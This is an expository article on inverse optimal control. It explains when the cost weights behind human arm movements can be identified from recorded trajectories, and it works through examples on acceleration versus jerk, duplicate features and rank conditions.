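# Identifiability of cost weights from demonstrated continuous trajectories

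## Cost weights and what it means to identify them

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring, from recorded movement, the cost that the movement minimises. It is studied in robotics, biomechanics and neuroscience, and in machine learning it is called inverse reinforcement learning. In the usual model, a person reaching for a cup or a driver changing lanes trades off several quantities, such as acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and joint torque. A feature is one such quantity computed over a whole trajectory, for example the integral of squared jerk. The cost is a weighted sum of features, and the weight vector is the list of their weights. A demonstration is one recorded trajectory of states (joint angles and velocities, for an arm) and, where available, of the controls that produced them. Identifiability is the question of whether only one weight vector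 is consistent with the demonstrations.

### One arm reach, forwards and backwards

Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, simulate an arm that moves in a vertical plane. It has two links, each one metre long and one kilogram in mass. It starts almost hanging from the shoulder and has 1.2 seconds to bring its tip to a point 1.5 metres in front of the shoulder and 0.6 metres above it. They cut the movement into 120 samples, $\Delta t = 0.01$ seconds apart. With $q_k$ for the two joint angles at sample $k$, and dots for rates of change, the dynamics are

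$$q_{k+1} = q_k + \Delta t\,\dot q_k, \qquad \dot q_{k+1} = \dot q_k + \Delta t\,\ddot q_k .$$

Two further equations pin the first sample to the starting posture and the last one to the goal. Infinitely many movements satisfy all of this. The model picks the one with the lowest cost

$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i ,$$

where the features $\phi_i$ are squared joint velocity, squared joint torque, squared velocity of the arm's tip, squared joint jerk and squared rate of torque change, each summed over the movement. Finding that movement for given weights is the forward problem.

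The weights affect the shape of the reach. If all the weight is on torque, the arm first swings backwards to use gravity, whereas if all the weight is on the velocity of the tip, the tip travels in a straight line. The inverse problem is to find the weights $w_i$ given the trajectory, the dynamics, the start, the goal and the list of features.

The demonstrated trajectory is already known, but its cost weights can help explain it and plan new movements. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) recorded twenty people pointing at a vertical bar to find out whether the nervous system minimises one cost or a mixture, and used the weights to answer this. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) want costs that generate similar movements in new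 contexts. A planner can minimise the same cost from any starting posture, whereas a recording of one reach does not supply a reach from another posture. Direct imitation, which fits a control rule to the data without a cost behind it, is vulnerable to situations that the data do not cover, according to *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025).

### Scale invariance and normalisation

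One ambiguity is always there. For any $c > 0$,

$$\arg\min_z \sum_i c\,w_i\,\phi_i(z) \;=\; \arg\min_z \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(z).$$

Multiplying every weight by a positive constant $c$ changes the value of the minimum but not the minimising trajectory $z$. An exactly optimal trajectory can therefore reveal only the ratios between weights, not their overall size. If all weights are zero, every trajectory has the same cost and is therefore optimal, so an estimator that can return zeros can explain any data. *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* (2014) adds a normalising constraint to exclude this case.

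A normalisation picks one representative from each family of rescaled vectors. Three are common, and they do not exclude the same things:

| Normalisation | What (2, 3, 5) becomes | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to one | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | The zero vector and, where negative weights are allowed, every vector whose entries sum to zero or less |
| Unit length | (0.32, 0.49, 0.81) | The zero vector only |
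| First weight fixed at 1 | (1, 1.5, 2.5) | Every vector whose first entry is zero or negative |

Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, make the weights sum to one. This loses no generality if no weight may be negative. But the ban on negative weights is a separate assumption, and it can rule out more cost vectors than it seems to. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, give a small example from linear programming. Someone minimises $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ subject to $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_1 \ge x_2$, and chooses the corner $(0,0)$. Every non-negative combination of $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$ makes that choice optimal. Requiring the cost vector to have unit length leaves a whole arc of possible vectors, while requiring non-negative weights that sum to one leaves only $(1,0)$. The data are the same in both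 cases, so the unique answer comes from the sign restriction rather than the decision-maker's choice.

Fixing one weight is convenient because it removes an unknown. *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (Molloy, Ford and Perez, 2020) does this, as does *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024), which sets the first parameter to 1 to obtain a canonical solution. The method fails when the true value of the fixed weight is zero. If the true weights are $(0, 3, 5)$, no rescaling turns the first entry into 1, so the estimator will either settle on a wrong vector or push the other weights towards infinity to make the first negligible. Berret and colleagues, who fixed the weight on angular acceleration, write that a bad choice shows up during the optimisation and that the remedy is to set that weight to zero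 and fix another one.

Mehrdad and colleagues object that this procedure strongly constrains the relative size of the weights. In principle, every ratio is still possible, provided the true value of the fixed weight is positive. The objection applies better to numerical practice, where a bounded or local search may never reach a very large ratio.

### Units, and why a large weight need not matter much

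The size of a feature's weight depends on the feature's units. For the same movement, squared joint acceleration is about 3,283 times as large (the square of $180/\pi$) in degrees as in radians, so its weight must be smaller by that factor for the cost to stay the same. A ranking of features by weight therefore depends partly on the choice of units.

The pointing data of Berret and colleagues show that a feature's weight can be a poor guide to its share of the total cost. For their most typical subject, the fit put a substantial weight on the geodesic feature, which measures path length in a geometry based on kinetic energy, but that term supplied less than 1% of the total cost. Mechanical energy supplied 58% and angular acceleration 28%. Across subjects, the weight on energy was roughly ten times the weight on angular acceleration, yet energy made up about 40% of the cost and the joint-smoothness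 terms about 35%.

The share $w_i\phi_i / \sum_j w_j\phi_j$ does not depend on units and is the better summary, but it does not quite measure importance. A heavily penalised feature may have a small share because the optimal movement keeps that feature small.

### Identifiable, and practically identifiable

Weights are identifiable when only one weight vector, after normalisation, is consistent with the data. Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, formally define a local version of this for linear dynamics and convex features. They treat the penalty on control effort as known, which fixes the scale of the weights. The true weights are then locally identifiable if no other vector in some neighbourhood of them produces the same optimal states and controls. A vector outside that neighbourhood may still produce them.

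Their sufficient condition applies where the optimal trajectory varies smoothly with the weights. Let $D$ be the derivative of the trajectory with respect to the weights, so that a small change $h$ in the weights moves the trajectory by approximately $Dh$. If $Dh = 0$ only for $h = 0$, every small nonzero change in the weights changes the trajectory, and the weights are locally identifiable. This condition on $D$ is equivalent to the matrix $G = D^\top D$ having only positive eigenvalues.

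The size of the smallest eigenvalue of $G$, $\lambda$, affects how accurately the weights can be estimated from noisy data. A change of size $\|h\|$ in the worst direction moves the trajectory by only $\sqrt{\lambda}\,\|h\|$, so a measurement error of size $\delta$ can lead to an error of roughly $\delta/\sqrt{\lambda}$ in the weights. For $\lambda = 0.0001$, the error in the weights can be about 100 times the measurement error, even though the weights are identifiable in the strict sense. They are practically identifiable only if they can also be estimated with acceptable error at the noise level of real data. The acceptable error depends on the use, but the measure of error should at least ignore scale. Jin and colleagues multiply the estimate by the positive factor that brings it closest to the true vector, then report the remaining distance as a fraction of the true vector's length.

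When identification fails, it helps to know where the fault lies, because more data will not always cure it.

The choice of cost family may make the weights impossible to identify. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* gives an example in which zero control is always optimal, whether the cost is the square of the control or its fourth power. If both are included as features, their weights cannbe learned from this behaviour. Less obvious cases arise in inverse LQR, where the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. When there are fewer controls than states, one can change the state weights along the trajectory and at its end together so that the total cost changes only by an amount that does not depend on the control. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) treats this as a source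 of ambiguity in addition to scale.

Even with suitable features, a particular trajectory may not contain enough information to identify the weights. Jin and colleagues give the example of a system resting at its equilibrium, which satisfies the optimality equations but does not help distinguish between weights. They test whether a trajectory is informative by checking the rank of a matrix built from it. Recording the same behaviour again does not help, though recording a different movement might. For linear programs, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that repeated observations of one decision cannot shrink the set of costs compatible with it.

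Noise is the remaining cause of ambiguity. Exact data would determine a single weight vector in this case, but the recording is noisy, and the features vary so nearly together that quite different weights produce almost the same movement.

### Predicting the movement is a different achievement

Estimated weights can be wrong even when the movement they produce fits well. Bečanović and colleagues simulated an optimal arm reach with known weights, added noise to it, and then estimated the weights. At some noise levels, the recovered joint angles matched the true ones well, but the recovered weights did not. They attribute this to correlated features, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. Changing the weights in certain directions hardly changes the optimal movement, so the estimator shifts them in those directions to fit the noise slightly better.

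The true weights are unknown for real people, so researchers often have only prediction error to judge their estimates by, though it can exclude some costs. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, predictions from a purely energetic cost differed from the recorded hand positions by 15.5 cm on average, compared with 11.4 cm for a purely dynamic cost, 6.2 cm for a purely kinematic cost and 5.5 cm for a composite of the three. These results are strong evidence against energy alone, but because the last two errors did not differ significantly, we can't tell from them whether energy has any weight.

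A bad fit is no more informative about the weights. Mehrdad and colleagues report an average joint-angle error of 15.4 degrees for the fixed weights of Berret and colleagues, and argue that at errors of this size many combinations of costs fit equally poorly. Their argument seems right, but it also applies, with less force, to their own estimates for individual subjects and postures, which have an error of 9.6 degrees even though the weights can change during the movement.

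Whether the gap matters depends on what the weights are for. If two weight vectors produce the same movement in every task a robot will ever face, its designer can use either. A scientist who claims that people minimise energy needs to know which vector is correct. Even the designer needs more than agreement on the recorded task, since the two vectors may produce different movements for the next target.

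### Three families of estimators

Bilevel estimation uses two nested loops. The inner loop solves the forward problem for a candidate weight vector $w$ and returns the optimal trajectory $\hat z(w)$. The outer loop compares this trajectory with the demonstration $y$ and adjusts the weights to reduce the distance between them, typically $\|\hat z(w) - y\|^2$. With several demonstrations, the outer loop sums the distances. Berret and colleagues fitted one weight vector to each of twenty subjects, using movements from five starting postures, and solved about 10,000 forward problems in total.

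Residual estimation never solves the forward problem. Write the dynamics, start and goal as one set of equations $h(z) = 0$. At a constrained minimum the first-order (KKT, for Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions require

$$\sum_i w_i \nabla \phi_i(z) + \nabla h(z)^\top \nu = 0 ,$$

where $\nu$ contains one multiplier, an auxiliary unknown, for each equation in $h$. Put the recorded trajectory in place of $z$, and every gradient becomes a known number. What remains is linear in the weights and multipliers. The left-hand side will rarely vanish exactly on real data, so the estimator takes the normalised weights, and the multipliers, that make its squared length as small as possible. Molloy and colleagues work with a version that processes the recording one sample at a time.

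Maximum entropy fitting drops the assumption that the demonstration is exactly optimal. It gives each trajectory a probability

$$p(z \mid w) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(z)\Big),$$

so that cheap movements are likely and expensive ones unlikely but possible, and it chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The overall scale now has an effect, since doubling all weights concentrates the probability on the cheapest movements, and the scatter in the data can therefore fix it. Turning the proportionality into an actual probability would take a sum over all possible trajectories, which *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as impossible. Mehrdad and colleagues sum over a finite set instead, and add to it the new trajectory that each accepted update of the weights produces.

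## Acceleration and jerk in one movement, worked by hand

The smallest case in which weight recovery can both succeed and fail has one coordinate and two features. Let $q(t)$ be a joint angle, or the position of a hand along a straight line, over a duration $T$. The cost is

$$J = w_a\int_0^T \ddot q^{\,2}\,dt + w_j\int_0^T \dddot q^{\,2}\,dt .$$

Position, velocity and acceleration have known values at both ends. Because of scale invariance the only unknown is the ratio $w_a/w_j$.

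### The optimality equation and its solutions

Add a small perturbation $\varepsilon\eta(t)$ to the optimal movement, where $\eta$, $\dot\eta$ and $\ddot\eta$ vanish at both ends so that the end conditions still hold. At a minimum the cost must not change to first order in $\varepsilon$:

$$\int_0^T \left(w_a\,\ddot q\,\ddot\eta + w_j\,\dddot q\,\dddot\eta\right)dt = 0 .$$

Integrating the first term by parts twice and the second three times moves all the derivatives onto $q$. With $q^{(n)}$ for the $n$-th derivative, this leaves

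$$\int_0^T \left(w_a\,q^{(4)} - w_j\,q^{(6)}\right)\eta\,dt = 0 .$$

This holds for every permitted $\eta$ only if the bracket is zero throughout:

$$w_a\,q^{(4)} - w_j\,q^{(6)} = 0 .$$

It is a special case of the Euler–Poisson equation, which *Multifractality of human upper-limb velocity tracks motor optimization via hand dominance experiment* (2026) applies to jerk alone. Since $J$ is convex, any solution that meets the end conditions minimizes $J$.

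Trying $q = e^{rt}$ gives $r^4(w_a - w_j r^2) = 0$. The root zero occurs four times and produces a cubic, and the other two roots are $\pm k$:

$$q(t) = c_0 + c_1t + c_2t^2 + c_3t^3 + A e^{kt} + B e^{-kt}, \qquad k = \sqrt{w_a/w_j} .$$

The six end conditions determine the six coefficients. The weights enter only through $k$, which has units of one over time.

If $A$ or $B$ is nonzero, one noiseless trajectory is enough to identify the weights in the strict sense. Its fourth derivative is not identically zero, and $k^2 = q^{(6)}/q^{(4)}$ whenever $q^{(4)}$ is nonzero. This is not a practical way to estimate $k$ from a real recording, because differentiating six times would greatly amplify the noise.

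If $A$ and $B$ are both zero, the trajectory is a cubic, both derivatives vanish, and the equation reads $0 = 0$ whatever the weights. Take a movement over distance $D$ that starts and stops with zero velocity and follows

$$q = D\,(3s^2 - 2s^3), \qquad s = t/T .$$

The cubic's acceleration is $6D/T^2$ at the start and $-6D/T^2$ at the end. If the end conditions require these values, the cubic is optimal for every ratio of the two weights, so an estimator can reproduce the movement perfectly with any weights.

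### From rest to rest

A more natural reach starts and ends with zero velocity and zero acceleration. The optimal movement is then symmetric about its midpoint, so it is convenient to measure time as $u = s - \tfrac12$, position from the midpoint, and distance in units of $D$. Only the odd terms survive:

$$x(u) = a\,u + b\,u^3 + c\,\sinh(2\kappa u), \qquad \kappa = kT/2 .$$

The conditions at $u = \tfrac12$ are, for position, velocity and acceleration,

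$$\tfrac{a}{2} + \tfrac{b}{8} + c\sinh\kappa = \tfrac12, \qquad a + \tfrac{3b}{4} + 2\kappa c\cosh\kappa = 0, \qquad 3b + 4\kappa^2 c\sinh\kappa = 0 .$$

The last two give $a$ and $b$ in terms of $c$, and the first then gives $c$. Peak speed occurs at the midpoint, where it equals $a + 2\kappa c$. In units of $D/T$ it is

$$v_{\text{peak}} = \frac{3\kappa\,(\kappa\sinh\kappa - 2\cosh\kappa + 2)}{2\,(\kappa^2\sinh\kappa - 3\kappa\cosh\kappa + 3\sinh\kappa)} .$$

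When $w_a = 0$, the exponentials disappear and the optimality equation becomes $q^{(6)} = 0$. Its solution is the quintic $10s^3 - 15s^4 + 6s^5$, with a peak speed of $15/8 = 1.875$. This is the minimum-jerk model. Flash and Hogan (1985), in *The coordination of arm movements*, compared it with recordings of planar arm movements and found that it predicted both their qualitative features and their quantitative details. As $k$ grows, the path approaches the cubic $3s^2 - 2s^3$, whose peak speed is 1.5. It never reaches the cubic, because the cubic's acceleration is largest in magnitude at the two ends, where the end conditions require zero. The optimal movement's acceleration changes between zero and roughly the cubic's value over a time of about $1/k$ at each end. At $kT = 100$ the peak speed is still 1.53.

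The table gives three cases between these limits. The ratio that matters is $w_aT^2/w_j = (kT)^2$, which has no units.

| $kT$ | $w_aT^2/w_j$ | Peak speed, in $D/T$ | Largest distance from the minimum-jerk path in a 30 cm reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure jerk) | 0 | 1.875 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.873 | 0.08 mm |
| 3 | 9 | 1.856 | 0.7 mm |
| 10 | 100 | 1.746 | 4.8 mm |
| Limit (pure acceleration) | infinite | 1.5 | 16 mm |

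Going from $kT = 1$ to $kT = 10$ multiplies the ratio by 100 and lowers peak speed by about 7%. The last entry in the table is easy to check. The difference between the limiting paths is

$$(3s^2 - 2s^3) - (10s^3 - 15s^4 + 6s^5) = 3s^2(1-s)^2(1-2s) ,$$

which is largest at $u^2 = 1/20$, or $s \approx 0.28$ and $0.72$. There it is 5.4% of the distance, or 1.6 cm in a 30 cm reach. So the entire range of possible weights, from pure jerk to pure acceleration, has to fit into 1.6 cm.

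This makes the inverse problem very sensitive to measurement error. Suppose the true value of $kT$ is 3, so that $w_aT^2/w_j = 9$, and someone estimates this ratio from peak speed alone. A measurement 1% too high gives about 0.1, and one 1% too low gives about 19. Using the whole trajectory would give a better estimate, though every point on it varies within the same small range.

It also limits what we can infer about the cost from a successful minimum-jerk fit. Along the minimum-jerk path, the acceleration term is $(kT)^2/42$ times the jerk term. At $kT = 3$ it is about a fifth as large, yet leaving it out changes the predicted hand position by at most 0.7 mm. Flash and Hogan's result is good evidence that minimum jerk predicts reaching well, but much weaker evidence that acceleration has no weight in the cost.

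### Wrong end conditions look like preferences

The zero accelerations at the ends were an assumption, and it matters more than one might expect. Suppose the mover is free to choose its accelerations at the two ends. The perturbation $\ddot\eta$ then need not vanish there, and the optimality conditions require zero jerk at the ends instead. For a cost of pure jerk the optimal path becomes

$$x(u) = \tfrac{25}{16}\,u - \tfrac52\,u^3 + u^5 ,$$

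with a peak speed of 1.5625 rather than 1.875.

An analyst who assumed zero end accelerations for this movement would need $kT \approx 48$ to explain the peak speed of 1.5625, and would therefore infer $w_aT^2/w_j \approx 2{,}300$, when the true value is zero. Checking the fit near the two ends would reveal the mistake here, since the recorded acceleration there is clearly not zero. But smoothing can hide the acceleration at the ends, and so can the usual practice of trimming a recording where speed is low.

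Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* that if the model omits a constraint on the observed movement, the estimator may treat the constraint as a preference. The example above is the converse case, since the model has a constraint that the mover did not.

### Why duration matters

How much a movement reveals about the weights depends on its duration as well as on the weights themselves. For $k = 5$ per second, reaches lasting 0.2, 0.6 and 2 seconds have $kT = 1$, 3 and 10. A person with a fixed cost function would therefore produce all three intermediate movements in the table. The fastest reach would be almost indistinguishable from minimum jerk, and the slowest would have a visibly flatter speed profile.

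Jerk contains one more time derivative than acceleration, so it dominates fast movements. Doing the same movement in half the time multiplies the integral of squared acceleration by 8 and that of squared jerk by 32. For small $kT$, the peak speed falls below 1.875 by a fraction of only about $(kT)^2/840$, and halving the duration makes this fraction four times smaller.

Increasing the distance of the reach does not have the same benefit. The optimality equation is linear, so if the duration and weights stay the same, doubling the distance scales the trajectory by two without changing its shape. The larger movement may stand out better from a fixed amount of measurement noise.

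Pure costs also leave the shape unchanged when duration varies. If only jerk matters, peak speed is always $1.875\,D/T$. A systematic change in the shape of the speed profile with duration is therefore a sign of a mixture, provided the person keeps the same weights at every speed and the end conditions are right. Suitable recordings have long existed. *Kinematic models and human elbow flexion movements* (Wierzbicka and Wiegner, 1992) tested minimum jerk on single-joint movements of 5 to 50 degrees at different speeds. It also tested a model that minimises snap, the derivative of jerk, but testing two pure costs does not estimate the weights of a mixture.

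*A General Optimal Control Model of Human Movement Patterns II* (Hagler, 2017) is a good example of a model that predicts well but leaves its weights almost undetermined. The model treats the hand as a point mass and penalises squared force and squared rate of force change. Since force is mass times acceleration, this is the acceleration–jerk cost again, with the same cubic-plus-exponential solution. Hagler assumes $kT < 2$ and then drops the force term to derive Fitts' law, which states that the time to hit a target rises with the logarithm of one plus the ratio of distance to target width.

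This assumption is reasonable for predicting duration. Under it, the leading correction from the force term is less than 1% of the movement time, and the simplified formula matches the standard form of Fitts' law, fitted to computer-mouse data, with $R^2 = 0.98$. The peak speed at $kT = 2$ is also within half a percent of the pure-jerk value. Because the force term makes so little difference, we cannot estimate its weight from the fit.

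Hagler instead bounds $k$ by assuming that $kT < 2$ even for the longest predicted mouse movement, the same assumption that allowed him to drop the term. That movement takes about 1.3 seconds, so $k$ must be below about 1.5 per second under this assumption. The 1.3 seconds include about 0.24 seconds of planning, during which the hand does not move. Without the planning time, the bound is roughly 1.9 per second.

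### A third feature, and the need for both modes

Add the integral of squared velocity, with weight $w_v$. The same integration by parts gives

$$w_j\,q^{(6)} - w_a\,q^{(4)} + w_v\,\ddot q = 0 ,$$

and trying $q = e^{rt}$ now gives

$$r^2\left(w_j r^4 - w_a r^2 + w_v\right) = 0 .$$

The double root at zero produces a straight line in time. The bracket is a quadratic in $r^2$. Call its roots $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and suppose first that they are positive and different. Each belongs to one exponential mode, made up of $e^{\sqrt{\rho}\,t}$ and $e^{-\sqrt{\rho}\,t}$. By the usual relations between the roots and coefficients of a quadratic,

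$$\frac{w_a}{w_j} = \rho_1 + \rho_2, \qquad \frac{w_v}{w_j} = \rho_1\rho_2 .$$

Finding the two unknown ratios requires both roots. A trajectory that contains only the first mode gives the single equation $w_j\rho_1^2 - w_a\rho_1 + w_v = 0$. For $\rho_1 = 4$, the weights $(w_v, w_a, w_j) = (4, 5, 1)$ satisfy it. So do $(8, 6, 1)$ and $(0, 4, 1)$, the last of which puts no weight on velocity. If the end conditions excite only this mode, all three costs have the same optimal movement.

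Rest-to-rest reaches do not have this problem because they always contain both modes. If one mode were missing, the centred solution would be $a\,u + c\,\sinh(mu)$ for some rate $m$, and zero acceleration at the end would force $c = 0$. That would leave motion at constant speed, which does not start or stop at rest. An exact recording therefore determines both ratios.

If $w_a^2 < 4w_vw_j$, the two roots are complex conjugates and the solutions oscillate as they grow or decay. A real trajectory that contains one root also contains the other, so a single oscillating term gives both equations. The cubic from before now implies that $w_v = 0$, because $q^{(4)}$ and $q^{(6)}$ vanish along it but $\ddot q$ does not. The ratio of the other two weights remains unknown.

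The pattern continues with more derivatives. The cost in *Optimal control of differentially flat underactuated planar robots* (2026) penalises the first six derivatives of one coordinate. The solution combines exponential and oscillating terms, and twelve end conditions determine its twelve coefficients. If each squared derivative has its own weight, there are five weight ratios to find from five values of $r^2$. A trajectory that lacks some of the terms may not determine all the ratios. The rank theorems generalise this counting to systems that cannot be solved by hand.

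### Exact duplicates

The acceleration and jerk costs are near-duplicates. Minimising one usually gives a slightly different movement from minimising the other, so better measurements or a more suitable duration can separate them. Neither would help if the costs were exact duplicates.

Take a single joint without gravity or friction, with moment of inertia $I$. Torque is $\tau = I\ddot q$, so

$$w_a\int\ddot q^{\,2}\,dt + w_\tau\int\tau^2\,dt = \left(w_a + I^2w_\tau\right)\int\ddot q^{\,2}\,dt .$$

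The acceleration weight $w_a$ and the torque weight $w_\tau$ affect the joint's movement only through the sum $w_a + I^2w_\tau$. With $I = 0.2$ kg m², the pairs $(w_a, w_\tau) = (1, 0)$, $(0.6, 10)$ and $(0, 25)$ all give a sum of 1. Even if the jerk weight fixes the overall scale, we cannot tell from the data whether the person cares about acceleration, torque or both. We also cannot separate the weights on joint speed and hand speed. A hand at distance $\ell$ from the joint moves at $\ell\dot q$, so its squared speed is $\ell^2$ times the squared joint speed, and we can recover only $w_{\text{joint}} + \ell^2w_{\text{hand}}$.

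Having the person hold an object can help determine both cost weights, which repeating the same movement cannot do. The object increases $I$, so the recordings give a second sum with a different coefficient. The two sums determine both cost weights, relative to jerk, if the person's cost stays the same while holding the object.

Friction is an instructive case because it separates two features and ties three together. With a friction coefficient $f$ the torque becomes $I\ddot q + f\dot q$. Squaring it produces a cross term $2If\,\dot q\ddot q$, which is the derivative of $If\,\dot q^{\,2}$ and integrates to zero between two states of rest. Hence

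$$\int\tau^2\,dt = I^2\int\ddot q^{\,2}\,dt + f^2\int\dot q^{\,2}\,dt .$$

Torque is no longer a multiple of acceleration, so their weights can be separated. But if squared velocity is also a feature, torque is an exact combination of acceleration and squared velocity, and the weights are ambiguous again, which checking features in pairs would not reveal.

### How gravity or a second link can break the tie

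For an arm segment of mass $m$ whose centre of mass lies at distance $d$ from the joint,

$$\tau = I\ddot q + mgd\,\sin q ,$$

where $q$ is the angle from hanging straight down. Squared torque now contains $\sin^2 q$ and $\ddot q\,\sin q$ as well as $\ddot q^{\,2}$. Acceleration costs the same at any angle, but torque is cheaper near the vertical, where gravity has little leverage. A person who minimises torque will therefore move differently from one who minimises acceleration.

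Gravity has to vary with posture to separate the cost of squared force from that of squared acceleration. If a hand lifts a mass straight up, the force is $m(\ddot q + g)$ and its square is $m^2(\ddot q^{\,2} + 2g\ddot q + g^2)$. The middle term integrates to a multiple of the change in velocity, which is zero from rest to rest, and the last term is constant. The two costs therefore differ only by the factor $m^2$ and an added constant, neither of which changes which movement is optimal.

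A second link has a similar effect to varying gravity, even in a horizontal plane. Berret and colleagues write the torques of their two-joint arm as

$$\tau = M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + G(q) + F\dot q ,$$

where $M$ is the inertia matrix, $C$ contains the forces that arise because the links rotate, $G$ is gravity and $F$ is friction. The inertia at the shoulder depends on how far the elbow bends, and accelerating the elbow requires torque at the shoulder too. No constant turns squared acceleration into squared torque for all postures. Hand speed also stops being a multiple of joint speed. With links of length one, its square is

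$$\dot q_1^{\,2} + (\dot q_1 + \dot q_2)^2 + 2\cos q_2\;\dot q_1(\dot q_1 + \dot q_2) ,$$

which depends on the elbow angle $q_2$. Lock the elbow, and the arm is a single joint again with the original tie.

The separation can be complete in simulation. *Structured Jacobian Construction for Motion Optimization with High-Order Time Derivatives* (2026) generates an optimal movement of a multi-link system under a cost that combines joint velocity, acceleration, jerk and torque, then recovers the weights with an error of $1.07\times10^{-7}$. The estimator used the same model and features that generated the movement. The result proves that the four features need not be duplicates in a system with several links, but such a small error can't be expected from recordings of people.

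With several joints, cost terms that were exact duplicates often become near duplicates. Rebula and colleagues point out that torque change and jerk are hard to tell apart because force is roughly proportional to acceleration, and they expect the same difficulty with squared and cubed torque. Adding joints also doesn't always separate jerk of the hand from jerk of the joints. *Components of the end-effector jerk during voluntary arm movements* (2000) concludes that minimising jerk-related terms for the individual joints is a good approximation to minimising jerk of the hand.

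Features can also be near-duplicates when their formulas look different. Rebula and colleagues gave their estimator three features that had played no part in generating a simulated walk, and in one condition it assigned them substantial weight. A combination of step length and foot height had much the same effect on the gait as the true cost. The resulting trajectory was nearly as accurate as in one of their tests without the extra features, so the quality of the fit did not reveal that the weights were wrong.

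Some tasks can make the differences larger. Berret and colleagues note that minimum hand jerk, minimum torque change and minimum variance all predict point-to-point reaches in a horizontal plane acceptably. In their task, the target is a vertical bar and the final height is free, so different costs predict different heights as well as slightly different routes.

Mehrdad and colleagues report that joint acceleration and torque change both contribute to human reaching, and conclude that people regulate the smoothness of their movement and of their muscles' output. On a single joint without gravity or friction, torque change is $I\dddot q$, so this is the same acceleration–jerk mixture we started with. Their arm has more than one joint, which gives the estimator more information. Still, a good fit is especially weak evidence for a mixture of two such similar features.

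They also believe including velocity data probably helped identify the weights. The worked example gives this some support, because between $kT = 1$ and $kT = 10$ the peak speed changes by about 7%, while the position never changes by more than 1.6% of the distance. However, if the velocities come from differentiating the recorded positions, they contain no new measurement. Including them only changes which discrepancies the fit penalises most, and differentiation amplifies the noise as well as the signal.

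## Rank theorems for optimality residuals

In the one-joint example, the formula for the optimal movement showed when a recording would determine the weights. An arm with several joints usually has no such formula, but its recorded trajectory still gives linear equations for the weights. The rank of their coefficient matrix shows whether they have only one solution.

### Removing the multipliers

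Let $z$ list the $N$ numbers that describe a discretised trajectory. Put the gradients of the $r$ features side by side as the columns of a matrix $\Phi$, and let $C = \nabla h(z)$ be the Jacobian of the equations for the dynamics, start and goal. The first-order condition behind residual estimation is then

$$\Phi w + C^\top \nu = 0 .$$

Nobody records the multipliers $\nu$, so it helps to remove them. Take a matrix $Z$ whose columns span the null space of $C$. Each column is a small change to the trajectory that still satisfies the dynamics, start and goal to first order. Because $CZ = 0$, multiplying by $Z^\top$ leaves

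$$M w = 0, \qquad M = Z^\top \Phi .$$

This step loses no information, because if $Mw = 0$, then $\Phi w$ is orthogonal to every permitted change and must be a combination of the rows of $C$. The coefficients of that combination give the multipliers.

The entry of $M$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which feature $j$ changes when the trajectory moves along permitted change $i$. The equation therefore requires the weighted rates to sum to zero for every permitted change.

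If $M$ has rank $r-1$, its null space is a line, and only one weight vector satisfies the equations after normalisation. If the rank is lower, the solutions form a space of at least two dimensions. For the cubic path in the acceleration–jerk example, every entry of $M$ is zero, so its rank is 0, but a unique solution requires rank 1. If $M$ has rank $r$, only the zero vector solves the equations, and the trajectory is not optimal for any weighting of the listed features. The list may lack a feature, the dynamics may be wrong, or the person may have changed their cost halfway through. Noise can also raise the rank to $r$, so the matrix from a real recording nearly always has rank $r$.

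First-order conditions hold at maxima and saddle points as well as minima, and if $w$ satisfies them then so does $-w$. Under mild regularity conditions, every weight vector for which the trajectory is optimal lies in the null space, so rank $r-1$ is enough to prove identifiability. A lower rank does not by itself prove ambiguity, because some vectors in the null space may make the trajectory a maximum or break a rule against negative weights. It does prove ambiguity when the dynamics are linear, the features are convex and the true weights are strictly positive, because a small enough move from the true weights within the null space keeps every weight positive and the trajectory remains a minimum.

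According to Jin and colleagues, the idea of estimating an objective by minimising the violation of the KKT conditions first appeared in Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd's *Imputing a convex objective function* (2011). In *Inverse Optimal Control for Deterministic Continuous time Nonlinear Systems*, Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013) built a residual from Pontryagin's minimum principle, the counterpart of the KKT conditions in optimal control, to avoid repeatedly solving a forward problem. Molloy, Ford and Perez (2018) then gave a sufficient condition for recovering the weights from a complete trajectory.

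### A matrix for part of a trajectory

Recordings are often incomplete, and a segment of an optimal trajectory may not be optimal by itself, because the person was also preparing for what came next. Jin and colleagues account for this by adding one more unknown to the equations.

Suppose that the system has $n$ states and $m$ controls and follows $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$. Let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the derivatives of $f$ with respect to the state and the control, and let $\Phi^x_k$ and $\Phi^u_k$ contain the corresponding derivatives of the features at step $k$. The optimality conditions are

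$$\nu_k = \Phi^x_k w + A_k^\top \nu_{k+1}, \qquad 0 = \Phi^u_k w + B_k^\top \nu_{k+1} .$$

Take a segment of $l$ steps that starts at time $t$. The left-hand equation expresses each multiplier through the next one, so repeated substitution removes all of them except the last. The right-hand equation then gives $m$ conditions for each step, which together form

$$H(t,l)\begin{bmatrix} w \\ \nu_{t+l+1}\end{bmatrix} = 0 .$$

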